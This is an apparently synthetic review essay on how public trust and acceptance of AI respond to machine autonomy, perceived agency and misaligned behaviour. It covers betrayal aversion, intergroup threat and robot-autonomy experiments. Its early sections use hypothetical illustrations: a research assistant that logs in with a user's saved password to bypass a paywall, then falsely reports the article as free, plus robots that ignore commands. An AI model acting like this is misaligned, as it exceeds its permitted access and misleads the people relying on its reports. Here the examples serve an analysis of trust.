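# How Public Trust in AI Responds to Machine Autonomy, Agency and Misaligned Behaviour

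## What counts as trust, and what counts as a sign of machine agency

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to make themselves vulnerable to AI systems, or to the companies that build them, because they expect the systems to serve them well. Older research on trust in machines dealt mostly with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, which did a fixed job while an operator watched. Newer systems called AI agents browse the web, run code and write documents, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Researchers now have to ask, as they hardly had to before, whether people trust and accept AI less when it acts on its own, when it seems to have a mind or goals, or when it works against the people it is supposed to serve.

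*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the running example of a research assistant that shares the user's computer, including the browser. A user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. In one version, the assistant reaches an article behind a paywall, stops, and lets the user decide what to do. Suppose that another version finds a password saved in the browser, logs in, reads the article and finishes the report overnight. One user might be pleased that the assistant got past the paywall without bothering anybody, while another might change all her passwords. They may disagree about how good the assistant is at its job, who was in charge of it, whose side it is on, or whether it broke a rule. A poll asking whether they "trust AI" would not distinguish between these disagreements.

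### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Most researchers borrow their definition of trust from work on people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), written about colleagues and managers, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The definition applies only to parties that people see as acting with volition. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, includes machines. It defines trust as the expectation that a person or an automated system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Researchers on trust in AI use this definition more than any other, according to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which tests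 trust questionnaires. Combined, the two definitions describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system or its maker, in the expectation that it will serve one's goals.

Vulnerability separates trust from prediction. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Staff can predict the punishment, so they keep quiet. Similarly, a shopping assistant that steers every customer to its maker's own products is predictable, but a customer who knows this has no reason to trust it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes risk a precondition of trust in AI and defines distrust separately, as refusing to be vulnerable to another party because that party may not act in one's best interest. Distrust is therefore more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never thought about AI neither trusts nor distrusts it, though they may have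 to pick an answer on a questionnaire.

Some philosophers think the whole topic of trust in AI is a mistake. They argue that real trust requires a party that can bear goodwill or respond to a commitment. A program can do neither, so people can rely on AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) summarise this objection in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and reply that, even if correct, it concerns what AI is. Whether people nevertheless treat AI as something they can trust is a psychological question that surveys and experiments can address.

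Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a task, whatever one says about trusting it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. That attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Often they don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also think little of a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, calls this "reliance without trust". Its example of reliance is a physician who accepts the predictions of a medical AI, which she might do with a great deal of trust or with none.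 A researcher who counts how often people take an AI system's advice has therefore measured reliance but not trust, as *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) notes.

People can rely on a system too much or too little. Raees and Papangelis call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. A warning that makes people use a system less may therefore help or harm them, depending on how often the system is right.

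Acceptance means approving of a system being used at all, by oneself or by others. A clerk at an insurance company may use an AI system forty times a day because her employer has built it into the claims software and she has no other way to close a claim. She may still reread every letter it drafts because she expects mistakes, and support a law banning such systems from claims work. Usage logs would show heavy reliance, a questionnaire would show low trust, and a poll would show low acceptance. Someone who never uses such a system may, on the other hand, be happy for insurers to use it. Everett and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

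Trust in AI may be trust in the system, in its developers, or in both. Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions of its own but carries those of its designers, so a judgement about a machine's purpose is partly a judgement about the people behind it. Still, a user may trust one and not the other. She may, for example, find a chatbot excellent but suspect the company of selling her conversations. Some questionnaires measure the two separately. In one that Everett and colleagues list, people rate both "The developers are trustworthy" and "I trust the system". Many other questionnaires don't separate them, so a low score could come from doubts about either. The distinction also matters for blame. Everett and colleagues relay the worry that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention to the system and away from the developers who are responsible for it.

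### Four signs of machine agency

The vocabulary of agency is less settled than that of trust. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applies the term to "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) equates agency with the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Feng and colleagues call roughly that property autonomy, and reserve "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Psychologists often use "agency" for something an observer sees in a machine, whether or not it is there. Two experiments on "agency" may therefore have very little in common, because the word covers at least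 four different things, any of which can occur without the others.

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system operates without human instruction or intervention. Feng and colleagues grade it by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest level of autonomy. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability, so a very capable assistant has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Experiments on how people react to autonomy therefore have to hold the machine's ability constant, or people may be reacting to that instead.

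A system may also seem to have a mind. Psychologists commonly divide this impression in two: perceived agency, the belief that a system can think, plan and act, and perceived experience, the belief that it can feel. Both describe what an observer believes about the system, whether or not it is true. If the research assistant asked for permission at every paywall, but wrote in its progress notes that it was curious about an article and disappointed that it couldn't read it, some users would think it had more of a mind, though it would be no more autonomous. A conveyor that sorts parcels overnight without human help has a lot of autonomy, but hardly anyone believes it thinks.

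Misaligned preferences are goals that a system pursues, or seems to pursue, and that differ from those of its users or developers. The closest concept in the older literature is benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues define as the belief that the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. An assistant that favoured reports from publishers who pay its maker would not be benevolent in this sense, even if it broke no rule, because its goals would suit the developer and not the user. In other cases the goals suit neither, and even the developer does not expect them.

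Actual misconduct means deceiving or disobeying people. For example, an assistant told to leave its user's passwords alone might use one anyway to open an article, then list the article as free to read. Misconduct is a specific event that may harm someone, whereas a misaligned preference is a lasting tendency that may never show in the system's behaviour. A system with misaligned preferences might behave perfectly for years because somebody checks its work. A system can also disobey its user while pursuing the goal that user set, which is one way to interpret the assistant's overnight login.

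The remedies also differ. A developer could address a complaint about autonomy by letting the user approve each step. This would do little for a user who thinks the assistant picks its sources to favour paying publishers, since she would be approving choices from a list she already distrusts.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

When an AI system does harm, people have to work out what kind of failure it was. A competence failure is harm caused by a system's inability to do its task. An integrity failure is harm caused by a system deceiving people, breaking rules or pursuing a goal it was not given. The two can look the same to the user. If an AI research assistant cites an article that does not exist, it may have produced a plausible title by mistake, or it may have failed to find a source and made one up to hide that.

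Mayer and colleagues, writing about trust between people, trace it to ability, benevolence and integrity. By integrity they mean that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Lee and See adapt these three for machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why it was built). Everett and colleagues use a simpler division into performance trust and moral trust. They add that moral trust requires only that people judge the machine as if it had morals, whether or not it does.

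People may draw different conclusions from a single failure of competence than from a single failure of integrity, which is why the two are kept apart here. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains the difference by the assumptions people make about character. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly, so they treat one poor performance as weak evidence of low skill. They also assume that a dishonest person may act honestly when it pays or when somebody is watching, but that an honest person does not cheat, so they treat one act of cheating as proof of dishonesty. In the paper's examples, a player who hits one home run is still seen as a home-run hitter if he later strikes out, and someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler after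 many honest months. An integrity failure may also hurt more than an equal loss from bad luck, which economists call betrayal aversion.

It is far from certain that this reasoning applies to software. Kim and colleagues' argument relies on the possibility that a person who makes one mistake was having an off day, which is harder to say of a machine. A program that gets a sum wrong will often get it wrong again under the same conditions, so a user who knows this has reason to treat one error as a serious warning about its competence.

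### How researchers measure these things

Researchers most often measure trust with rating scales. They show people a list of statements about a system, ask how far they agree with each, and average the answers. What the average measures depends on the statements. Everett and colleagues list about a dozen scales, with between 3 and 40 items each. One widely used scale combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score, so a machine people consider highly capable but dishonest can score the same as one they consider honest but mediocre. A four-item scale includes the statements that an AI feature will help the respondent work more efficiently and that the respondent understands when to use it. Someone could agree with both and still expect the feature to deceive them. Another instrument scores reliability, capability, sincerity and ethicality separately, so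 researchers can detect a fall in one even if the others don't change. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the different items move together, but a high alpha doesn't establish that the items measure trust.

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of a situation in which the researcher randomly varies one detail. The groups should be alike in everything else, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the changed detail probably caused the difference. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,077 Americans to six groups. Everyone read about an opponent in a game, who was named either Michael or jdrx894 and was described as "a robot", as "an artificial intelligence" or as neither. This method is good at isolating causes, provided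 that the detail changes only one thing in the reader's mind. "Autonomous", for example, may suggest "advanced" to one reader and "unsupervised" to another. People are also responding to a written description, without a machine present or anything of their own at risk. And the readers are seldom a cross-section of the public. In this experiment, 66% of participants aged 25 or over had a college degree, compared with 39% of the population.

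The opponent was part of a trust game, a method from experimental economics that measures trust with sums of money instead of statements. In Oksanen and colleagues' version, a player starts with $1,000 and may send any part of it to the opponent. The experimenter triples whatever the player sends, and the opponent may return any amount of the tripled sum. The player gains only if the opponent returns more than a third of it. If the player sends $500, for example, the opponent receives $1,500. The player finishes with $1,250 if the opponent returns half, and with $500 if it returns nothing. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust because whether the player gets that money back depends on the opponent.

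The reasoning behind trust games is weaker when the opponent is an AI. Everett and colleagues remark that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so it is unclear what temptation the machine is supposed to resist. Players may also wonder whether the money goes to the machine's maker. In Oksanen and colleagues' experiment, the $1,000 was also imaginary and the opponent never made a move. They count measuring real behaviour among the strengths of trust games, but an imaginary transfer is closer to a questionnaire answer, and the claim applies much better to games where players can lose real money.

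Repeated polls track opinion over time by putting the same question either to a fresh sample each time or to the same people again. Fresh samples show whether overall opinion has shifted, but only a panel of the same people shows who changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. Small shifts may be due to chance. With 1,000 people drawn at random, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than 4. A larger shift after a public event, such as the AI agent incidents of 2026, fits the idea that the event changed opinion but does not prove it, because other news arrived in the same weeks and pollsters cannot measure what opinion would have been without the event. Comparisons over many years are also harder to interpret. Everett and colleagues note that the systems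 people meet today differ greatly from those in studies of a decade ago, so two polls with identical wording may have recorded opinions about different machines.

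## Why machine agency might raise trust or lower it

A machine that seems able to plan may look more useful, and so more worth trusting, but it may also look able to plan against its user. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, the management scholars Vanneste and Puranam try to explain both reactions with one theory. They argue that people see modern AI as more agentic than other technology but less agentic than humans. The more agentic an AI seems, the more capable people will think it is, which should raise trust. People will also care more about whether the AI itself is trustworthy and less about whether its designer is. But they will expect to suffer more if the AI violates their trust, which should lower it. Perceived agency can therefore raise or lower trust overall, so the theory is only useful if it helps predict which effect will be larger in a given case.

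### Trusting the machine or its designer

Vanneste and Puranam start from trust between people. In *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, a summary for business readers in INSEAD Knowledge, they point out that nobody needs to trust a person who has no choice about what to do. Older programs had no such choice because they followed rules their designers wrote. Modern systems learn from data and behave less predictably, so people are more likely to attribute intention and free will to them, especially when they can't tell how a system reached its answer.

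The more agency people see in a system, the more they hold it responsible for what it does, and the less they think about whoever built it. Vanneste and Puranam write, "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." Suppose a route planner keeps sending drivers past one chain of petrol stations. Most drivers who noticed would suspect the company that made it. If an assistant with a name and a voice recommended the same stations, some would feel that the assistant itself was working against them. A developer's reputation, good or bad, should therefore have less effect on trust in an AI that seems to have a mind of its own.

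How much of this applies today depends on how much agency people see in AI. In Sentience Institute's *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. On average, they rated AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants. If those ratings are a fair guide, most people would still have focused on the machine's designer rather than the machine itself.

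### The cost of being betrayed

The claim that violations hurt more when they come from an agent rests on experiments with people. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tried to separate the fear of betrayal from the fear of losing money. Players chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, the trust game, a stranger decided the outcome. The stranger received $15 for giving the player $15 and $22 for giving the player $8, and so had a reason to betray. In another version, both people's payoffs were unchanged, but a marble drawn from a bowl determined the outcome.

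Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked players how likely the good outcome would have to be before they would take the gamble over the sure $10. If the real probability was at least that high, the player gambled, and otherwise she took the $10. Players had no reason to misstate their figure, because naming one too high could make them miss a gamble they wanted, and naming one too low could commit them to a gamble they didn't want.

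A simple calculation gives the lowest probability, p, that a player should accept if she cares only about her average winnings:

p × 15 + (1 − p) × 8 = 10, so p = 2/7, or about 29%.

Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that being betrayed feels as bad to her as losing another $2. The bad outcome is then worth $6 to her when a person causes it, though she still receives $8:

p × 15 + (1 − p) × 6 = 10, so p = 4/9, or about 44%.

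The player's view of the stranger's honesty doesn't enter into either calculation. She demands better odds because she has more to lose.

The real players behaved as though being betrayed was worse than losing by chance. On average they demanded a 54% chance of the good outcome when a stranger decided, but only 32% when marbles determined it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also ran a version with marbles and no second person, to check whether the gap arose only because players minded a stranger getting more money than they did. The average was 37%, not significantly different from 32%. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that betrayal lowered the value of winning $8 by about half the difference in value between winning $15 and winning $8. The groups were small (31 players faced a stranger and 29 faced the marbles), and all the players were students. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and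 colleagues, 2008) extended the experiment from the United States to Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Across the six countries, players demanded odds about 15 percentage points better from a person than from chance. They demanded better odds from a person in every country, but the difference was not statistically significant in Brazil or China.

The same arithmetic shows how agency could make an AI seem more capable but leave people less willing to rely on it. A user who faces the same payoffs might give a plain program a 35% chance of success. She needs only a 29% chance to use it, so she does. She gives a more agentic assistant a 42% chance, but because she expects to feel betrayed if it fails, she now needs 44%, so she turns it down. Researchers would rank the assistant above the program if they asked her about reliability, but below it if they counted her choices.

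### Other explanations for the gap

Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider the possibility that players demanded better odds from strangers because they dislike giving up control. Losing control would bother a player whenever she handed over the decision, whereas betrayal would bother her only if it happened. In the illustration above, if losing control felt as bad as losing $1, the required probability would rise to 3/7, or 43%, which is almost exactly what it would be if betrayal felt as bad as losing $2. We therefore can't tell from the odds people demand which of the two they dislike. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal as the explanation because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. The two are harder to separate with AI, because a person who hands a task to an autonomous system gives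 up control whether or not the system seems to have a mind.

*Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) raises a more serious objection. Players in both games had to name their figure without knowing the real odds. Bohnet and Zeckhauser assumed this made no difference, and for perfectly consistent decision-makers it wouldn't. But most people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and they may treat unknown odds about a person differently from unknown odds about a bowl of marbles.

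Li and colleagues therefore measured these attitudes directly, by finding the lottery with known odds that a player considered as good as a bet on an uncertain event. Someone might, for example, value a bet that a stranger will be honest like a 40% lottery ticket, and value the opposite bet the same way. One of the two bets must win, so their values should add up to 100%, and the 20-point shortfall reflects a dislike of unknown odds. After accounting for such attitudes, Li and colleagues found no betrayal aversion, but they did find that people had trouble distinguishing degrees of trustworthiness. As a result, people preferred to bet on nature when a good outcome was likely and on other people when it was unlikely.

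Two other experiments suggest that betrayal aversion is at least partly real, despite this objection. *What you don't know won't hurt you* kept the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors could find out that someone had betrayed them. Investors put in about a third less when they could find out, which unknown odds can't easily explain. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that made the same choices as humans with the same probability. Players trusted the humans less, even after controlling for their beliefs and their attitudes to unknown odds. Software that reads facial expressions also recorded more anger towards human partners while the players were deciding. Attitudes to unknown odds affected trust too, so the 22-point gap in the original American experiment may overstate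 the effect of betrayal aversion.

### Whether people feel betrayed by machines

Bohnet and colleagues say that "nature does not choose, but agents do" to explain why people treat a stranger, who might act out of malice, differently from a bowl of marbles. An AI system falls somewhere between the two, and Vanneste and Puranam's theory implies that people will treat it more like the stranger as it seems more agentic.

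The best evidence so far concerns a very simple algorithm. *Till Tech Do Us Part* compares human and algorithmic financial advisers, and Kormylo's doctoral dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), gives the details. In the main experiment, 275 people played 40 rounds of an investment game, choosing each round whether to invest for themselves or leave the decision to an adviser. The adviser was an MBA student for some players and an algorithm for others. The same formula produced both advisers' recommendations. After ten rounds, some players read a warning that the adviser might occasionally over-invest on purpose, and others read that it might occasionally make an accidental error.

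The warning about deliberate over-investment reduced use of the human adviser by about 16 percentage points, while the warning about errors made almost no difference. Both results would be expected if people dislike betrayal. But the warning about deliberate over-investment did not significantly reduce use of the algorithm. Avoiding the human adviser cost players roughly $2.15 each, or a fifth of their earnings, though that estimate is less certain. In a second experiment, with students and a different human adviser, use of the human adviser fell by 12 points, a similar but statistically weaker result, and use of the algorithm again fell by less.

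Vanneste and Puranam's theory can accommodate this result, because the algorithm had no name, voice or apparent personality. Players saw only a graphic of it at work. The reminder on their screens was that the algorithm would "occasionally over-invest", which sounds more like a fault than a motive. Kormylo compared a human with a machine, but testing the theory requires comparing a plain machine with one that seems to have goals. People may react differently to chatbots. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that a large language model was making decisions on another person's behalf.

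An older result fits the theory less well, because it concerns an object with no apparent agency. Kormylo describes a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two air bags. With one, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the other, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have lived. The second is almost twice as safe, yet only about a third of participants chose it. Perhaps the others felt betrayed by the manufacturer, which would fit the idea that people look to the designer when a machine lacks agency. Or perhaps people react strongly whenever something meant to protect them does harm, whoever or whatever is responsible. In that case, a safety device or a medical AI could make people feel betrayed even if it didn't seem to have a mind.

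### Machines as a threat to people as a group

Intergroup threat theory offers a reason to distrust machines that, unlike betrayal, doesn't require a prior relationship of trust. The social psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan developed it to explain prejudice between groups of people, such as hostility towards immigrants. They distinguish realistic threats, which endanger a group's safety, power or resources, from symbolic threats, which endanger its values and identity. Feeling threatened can lead to prejudice even if the danger is imaginary. Złotowski and colleagues later tested whether the theory also describes reactions to autonomous robots.

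Realistic threat from machines covers lost jobs and physical danger. A system that runs without constant human direction raises both concerns, because it removes the job of directing it and the person who could stop it. Symbolic threat, which researchers on robots usually call identity threat, comes from machines that blur the distinction between themselves and human beings. People who think of planning, judgement or creativity as distinctively human may resent a machine that seems to have them, even if it is harmless.

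Realistic threat and identity threat can occur separately. A robot that picks strawberries day and night without supervision might put a whole village out of work, but nobody would think less of humanity because of it. A program that wrote moving poems about its own life might put very few people out of work and still disturb many. Machine autonomy should therefore matter most for realistic threat, and perceived agency or experience for identity threat.

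Under the theory, people can also object to a machine that serves its user perfectly. An accountant might rely on an AI system every day, find it honest and accurate, and for those reasons want the law to keep it out of her profession. She would show high reliance but low acceptance. A betrayal account would have trouble explaining her objection, because the system hasn't betrayed her and she doesn't expect it to.

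It is less clear that people think of AI systems as a group. They can easily imagine a humanoid robot as one of "them", but not a feature inside a spreadsheet. People who fear for their jobs may also blame the employer who buys the system, so their apparent fear of machines may partly be distrust of management.

### Agency as a sign of competence

Other researchers expect agency to raise trust, because people take it as evidence of ability. Planning and acting without help are difficult, so people infer that a machine that does both is capable. They judge other people the same way. If a hospital lets one junior doctor discharge patients alone and makes another ask first, patients will probably assume that the first is the better doctor, even if they have never seen either at work.

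Vanneste and Puranam include this effect in their theory, so the only disagreement is over whether it is larger than betrayal aversion. The effect has some general support. *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of about 20 years of empirical research, identifies a system's machine intelligence, meaning its level of capability, as an important influence on trust. Kormylo also cites research in which people were less averse to an algorithm if they believed it could learn from experience. Learning is one of the things that make modern AI seem agentic, so in that case a sign of agency apparently reduced aversion.

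But a system's ability is separate from its agency, so if people trust systems for their ability, agency raises trust only when people have to guess how capable a system is. Someone who has seen two systems achieve identical results doesn't need to infer their ability from how independent they seem. The competence account therefore predicts that agency will raise trust most for unfamiliar systems and difficult tasks, and that this effect will shrink as people learn how well a system performs.

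Competence also becomes less attractive when interests conflict, as when a brilliant negotiator represents the other side. If people suspect an AI of having misaligned preferences, signs that it plans well could lower their trust further. Competence could also lower trust by increasing realistic threat, since a capable machine is more likely to take people's jobs.

### The objection that machines cannot be trusted at all

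All of these accounts face the philosophers' objection that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. One way to distinguish reliance from trust goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. People who merely rely on something are disappointed when it fails, whereas people who trust someone can feel betrayed. A commuter whose alarm clock stops may be furious, but she has no grounds to think the clock wronged her. On this view the same is true of an AI system, and a person who feels betrayed by it has misunderstood what it is.

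In the working-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Vanneste and Puranam note that the literature on trust between people assumes a trustee with agency, without which trust is "undefined". Researchers who study machines make no such assumption, and often avoid the problem by writing about "confidence" instead. Vanneste and Puranam argue that people already see some agency in modern AI, and that this perception affects how they behave. Someone who thinks an assistant can make choices may worry about its motives and fear that it will betray her, whether or not it has motives. A person who sees it as only a tool will have confidence in the tool and reserve trust for its designer.

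The reply works for a theory of what people do, but it leaves open whether they should do it. Someone who accepts it could still think that designers should discourage people from seeing agency in their products. Donati (2025) looks for a middle position in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*. She argues against dismissing trust in autonomous systems as misplaced, but also against applying theories of "genuine" trust to them.

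Baier's distinction can also help researchers, because people who feel betrayed should behave differently in an experiment from people who are merely disappointed. The players who ignored the warning about the algorithm's deliberate over-investment treated the algorithm much as the philosophers recommend, as something to rely on. If people start punishing an AI more for a deliberate violation than for an equally harmful accident, they are treating it as something they trusted.

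### Predictions that experiments and surveys can test

Betrayal aversion and both kinds of threat could each explain a fall in trust, so researchers also have to measure what people think of the system's ability, its motives and the danger it poses. The table lists what each account predicts when a machine seems more agentic or acts more autonomously.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
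|---|---|---|
| Shift from designer to machine | Trust depends more on the system's apparent motives and less on the developer's reputation | The developer's reputation matters just as much for systems that seem highly agentic |
| Betrayal aversion | Trust falls most where the system could act against its user, and an integrity failure hurts more than an equally costly competence failure | People react alike to deliberate and accidental harm, however agentic the system seems |
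| Realistic threat | Autonomous machines seem more dangerous to jobs and safety, and acceptance falls even if they work well | Autonomy has no effect on how dangerous people think the machines are |
| Identity threat | People resist machines that seem to think or feel, even when jobs and safety are not at stake | A machine's apparent mind has no effect on how distinctive people feel human beings are |
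| Competence | Trust rises because people think the system more able, and the gain shrinks once they know its record | Agency leaves ratings of ability unchanged, even for unfamiliar systems |

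## Experiments that vary how autonomously a machine acts

Researchers can test whether autonomy itself makes people wary by showing two groups the same machine and changing only how independently it seems to act. The results conflict. People became more hostile to robots in general after watching robots that supposedly acted on their own. But people who read about, met or worked with one particular machine mostly trusted it about as much when it was more autonomous as when it was less so, and sometimes preferred the more autonomous version.

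### Robots that can ignore orders

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) found the hostile reaction in *Can we control it?*. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to the others as able only to follow commands.

Afterwards, the participants gave their views on robots in general. Those who had watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots as a greater realistic threat to people and a greater threat to human identity. They also had a more negative attitude towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. In this report's terms, opposition to research is a sign of low acceptance, but it doesn't show whether the participants would have trusted one of these robots to do a job for them.

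Złotowski and colleagues then tested whether feeling threatened could explain the hostility. Both kinds of threat partly explained it, and realistic threat was often the stronger of the two. This fits intergroup threat theory, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of the video itself, because the researchers randomly assigned which video people watched but not how threatened they felt. Some participants may have disliked the robots first and then agreed with the questionnaire's complaints about robots.

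A larger problem is that the "autonomous" robots could also disobey. Many people would be happy to work beside a warehouse robot that plans its own route between the shelves, but almost nobody would be happy to work beside one that keeps moving when the foreman shouts at it to stop. The participants heard about both properties together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to their hostility.

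Participants may also have taken "autonomous" to imply "highly capable", and capable robots can seem threatening however they are controlled. In a related experiment, Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues studied the combined effect of a robot's human-like appearance and its supposed ability. Participants saw robots in general as more threatening after watching a video of an android (a human-looking robot) that could allegedly outperform people.

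### Trust in one particular robot

People who dislike the idea of robots may still get on well with one in their own home. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) asked 163 German university students to imagine living with VIVA, a child-sized home robot that existed only as a concept and pictures. In the low-autonomy version, VIVA moved on command and waited to hear its name before offering to help. In the high-autonomy version, it moved around on its own, returned its owner's nod, welcomed her home and suggested music.

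Stapels and Eyssel expected autonomy to make people more ambivalent, meaning that they would have strong positive and strong negative feelings at once. A scale running from "bad" to "good" can hide ambivalence, because a person who is torn and a person who doesn't care may both choose the middle. The researchers therefore asked the students to list their positive thoughts (P) and negative thoughts (N) about having VIVA at home, and scored each list with this formula:

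ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

A student who listed three good things and three bad things would score 3, while one who listed six good things and no bad things would score −3. The average was 2.12 for the less autonomous robot and 2.02 for the more autonomous one, so autonomy made no detectable difference to the score.

The students also rated how conflicted they felt on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.96 for the less autonomous robot and 4.27 for the more autonomous one. Stapels and Eyssel report that this difference was significant but disappeared once they accounted for how readily each student takes up new technology. Even the original difference is doubtful. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming groups of about equal size, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

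Autonomy had no significant effect on trust either. The students' trust in VIVA's competence averaged 3.52 in the low-autonomy version and 3.56 in the high-autonomy version, and their trust in its goodwill averaged 2.65 and 2.89. They liked the more autonomous robot better (5.18 against 4.76) but were no more eager to live with it, and only 26% of all the students wanted to live with VIVA.

This result is only weak evidence that autonomy has no effect on trust, because the students barely noticed the difference in autonomy between the two scenarios. In a pilot study, other students had rated the scenarios almost two points apart on autonomy. In the main experiment the ratings were 4.18 and 4.55, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). A randomly chosen student who had read about the "very autonomous" robot would have given a higher autonomy rating than a randomly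 chosen student from the other group only about 57% of the time.

The students also rated the more autonomous robot's behaviour as more socially acceptable (4.99 against 4.54). Stapels and Eyssel argue that this can't explain why people felt more conflicted about that robot, since good behaviour should make people less conflicted. That is reasonable, but the difference in behaviour could still have affected the results on liking and trust. One of the three questions about liking was whether VIVA was polite. And if the friendly greeting raised trust by as much as autonomy lowered it, average trust would have stayed the same.

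The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that describing a home robot as somewhat more forthcoming probably doesn't change students' trust in it much. For trust in its competence, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a rise of about a third of a point. But VIVA asked for permission before it played music, so the students never judged a robot that acted without consent.

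Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, avoided differences in the robot's manners by keeping its behaviour the same and changing only what people were told about its autonomy. Thirty-three people met a Pepper robot in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. The experimenter told 16 of them that Pepper was acting independently and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, a person controlled it for both groups.

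Pepper asked its visitors to show an identity document, give a cat food and water, play Sudoku and dance. For the cat's water, visitors could choose between a bottle of red liquid and a bottle of clear liquid labelled "diluted cleaning solution". If they showed Pepper both, it recommended the clear one.

Believing that Pepper was autonomous made no significant difference to what people did. In the autonomous group, 13 of 16 showed their identity document and 7 of 16 danced, compared with 12 of 17 and 8 of 17 in the remote-control group. The groups also did not differ significantly in how capable, reliable and ethical they rated Pepper. But the autonomous group rated Pepper as more sincere, at 6.36 out of 7 compared with 5.16.

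A higher sincerity rating makes some sense if people see a remotely controlled robot as a puppet, since its words then belong to the person at the controls. It may also be a fluke, because when researchers compare two groups on four ratings, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and Fallahi and colleagues compared the groups on several other measures too. The groups also differed in other ways. People in the remote-control group watched somebody adjust the robot before every task, which may have made it seem less dependable, and they happened to be more conscientious on average. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, so it could have missed a moderate effect of autonomy on trust in either direction.

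### Machines as teammates

Research on teams of people and machines offers less evidence that autonomy raises trust than its reputation suggests. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, the psychologist Tom O'Neill presents a review of 76 experiments in which people worked with a machine that had its own role in the team. Twenty-four of them measured trust, but that count includes studies of other factors, such as how reliable the machine was or how well it explained itself. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, cite the same review for the claim that higher autonomy had a positive effect on trust, but they trace that claim to only one experiment.

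O'Neill concludes that higher autonomy tends to lead to better "outcomes". Researchers measured performance most often, in 70 of the 76 experiments. All the research took place in laboratories, with little at stake and with student teams assembled for the occasion. Fallahi and colleagues mention a separate meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which people tended to place more trust in more autonomous robots. However, unexpected behaviour from a highly autonomous robot could severely reduce that trust.

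Gall and Stanton point to one experiment, Azhar and Sklar (2016), *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*. Sixty people played a treasure-hunting game in which a robot searched an arena for objects. Each person played with two robots, one of which simply obeyed commands. The other discussed each decision with the person, exchanging reasons for and against it, and they had to agree before it acted. Teams performed significantly better when they shared decisions, and the players clearly preferred working that way.

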